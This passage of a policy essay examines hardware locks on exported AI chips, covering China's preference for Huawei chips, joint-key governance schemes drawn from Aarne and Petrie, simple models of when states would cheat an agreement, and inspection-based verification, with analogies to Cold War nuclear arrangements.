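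Part of the explanation may be that Chinese officials suspect a hidden lock, as they said of the H20. Another part may be that imports take orders away from Huawei, which needs those orders to improve its chips. The simple inequality leaves out this effect because it compares the value of the two kinds of chip in a single year. A government that expects to want its own chips in 2035 may accept worse ones in 2026, which is why China's side benefit is negative in the table. France made a similar choice when it paid for a small, vulnerable bomber force even though better American weapons were available.

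If Huawei is right, the policy has already changed the market. Eric Xu, the company's chief, said in the autumn, based on Huawei's own data, that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55 per cent in 2025, so Huawei would have overtaken it very quickly, with much help from both governments.

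Chinese companies meanwhile kept using American chips in rented data centres abroad, which supplied about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to them. De Gaulle had tolerated something similar when French units in West Germany used American warheads that he would not allow in France. The United States ended that arrangement in 1966, and its rule of November 2026 now restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected this rented capacity to grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China". It makes China's alternative to accepting locked chips worse in the short run, but also gives China more reason to improve that alternative.

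China cannot settle for a small independent capability as easily as France did. Gallois argued that France did not have to match the Soviet arsenal. But AI companies compete with one another, so a Chinese developer with a fraction of an American rival's computing power may keep losing ground. Chinese-made chips may still be good enough to run an army's logistics or a tax office, where a foreign lock would be most alarming.

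Refusal is therefore a realistic but expensive choice for China. It would be much harder for Brazil or Malaysia, which have no chipmaker like Huawei. That could change if Chinese factories produced enough chips to export in large numbers, since every country with access to unlocked Chinese chips would then have a higher *q*. Buyers would still have to consider whether the Chinese chips were really unlocked.

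### Who would vote on a joint lock

China is very unlikely to accept a lock whose key is held in Washington, so a lock that covered both China and the United States would need joint control. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign any new rules. The manufacturer builds their public keys into each chip's second processor. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, so that owners cannot keep using old ones. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the existing ones.

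Smaller states could form a bloc with one approver's vote. A member such as Belgium or Malaysia would then have to persuade its partners before it could block anything. Smaller allies were in a similar position in the early Nuclear Planning Group, where they took turns holding seats.

Joint control can make a buyer less secure than a single key holder would. Suppose, with invented numbers once more, that each of five governments has a 2 per cent chance per year of refusing to renew a buyer's licence, and that they decide independently. If all five must sign, the chance that at least one refuses is

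1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

With *D* at 400, the buyer's expected loss is about 38 a year, compared with 8 under one key holder. If any single signature is enough, the buyer loses its chips only if all five refuse at once, which is almost impossible. Real governments react to the same events and to each other, so the true figures would be less extreme. For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest the safer version, in which one major state's signature would keep a chip running.

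That version protects owners but restrains them less. An approver could agree to strict new rules in public and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, but if there are only three approvers, any two could then refuse extensions until the third met their demands. Requiring unanimity for new rules also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be.

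One remedy would be a permanent minimum. When a chip's rules expired, it would fall back to a basic mode in which small groups of chips could still run any workload. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. It would greatly reduce the damage from a failed vote. In the earlier example, if *D* fell from 400 to 100, a buyer with an alternative worth 80 would accept a risk of 20 per cent instead of 5. Aarne and Petrie expect such a fallback to be very hard to build into early versions, so the first countries to sign up might have to do without it.

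In the multilateral force, a fleet the allies planned to own jointly, every additional veto made it less certain that the weapons would fire when an ally needed them. A joint lock against dangerous AI is easier to make work, because it is meant to stop something and a veto helps do that. But data centres also have to keep running, and vetoes make that less certain, just as they did for the fleet's ability to fire.

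The approvers could let ordinary work continue unless they all agreed to stop it, but require everyone's consent for the largest training runs. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar arrangement, with stricter control over chips for developing AI than over chips for running finished models. The chips would have to distinguish the two kinds of work, which is still a research problem.

Chip negotiations among allies may well end as the talks on the fleet did, with the United States holding the key and a committee to discuss its use.

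### Would the leading country bind itself?

If American chips at home stay unlocked, joint control over exported ones would resemble the dual key on Thor, which gave Britain no power over the rest of the American arsenal. A full agreement on flexible guarantees would cover American data centres too, and Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival blocs would keep to it. Neither gains by cheating as long as

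*W* × (1 − *c*) × *a* < 1.

A bloc deciding whether to cheat values keeping the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at *W*, and either losing or catastrophe at 0. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *c*, and the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win is *a*. If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10 per cent, a bloc gains by cheating only if *a* is at least 74 per cent. If *W* is 2, that threshold falls to 56 per cent, and an agreement that took a few months to detect cheating might not survive.

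Aarne and Petrie also state that cheating is never worthwhile if *c*, the chance of catastrophe, is greater than 1/*W*, but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*. If *W* is 1.5, the correction lowers the threshold from 67 to 33 per cent. This helps their case, because a smaller chance of catastrophe is enough to deter cheating.

The leading country is the hardest to persuade. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and values victory 1.5 times as much as an agreement, it should join only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments are unlikely to adopt anything like their scheme unless they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons in power and danger. The Chip Security Act does not apply to chips that stay in the United States, which suggests Congress is still focused on controlling other countries' chips.

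Countries that can make chips would also find it easier to leave the agreement, because they could gradually produce unlocked ones. At present, though, no country can make the most advanced chips entirely by itself. Countries that only buy chips would not have this option, so the agreement would bind Germany or Brazil more tightly than the United States or China, even if the rules were identical.

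A hidden flaw could be worse than a state openly leaving the agreement, because one government might find a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuse to sign the update that would free everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make binding rules unacceptable to major states. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could supply its own guard processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. This might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. A country outside both blocs could trust this arrangement as long as it did not expect the two blocs to conspire.

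Verification without locks may be easier to accept than any of these locks. Each country would prove that it was following agreed rules, and the others would respond if it stopped, but nobody could switch off anyone else's chips. Scher and Thiergart found that most technical methods for verifying this would need years of research and some cooperation from the country being inspected. In the meantime, international inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Governments might admit inspectors more readily if they came from a body their country belonged to, as Euratom's inspectors did for West Germany.
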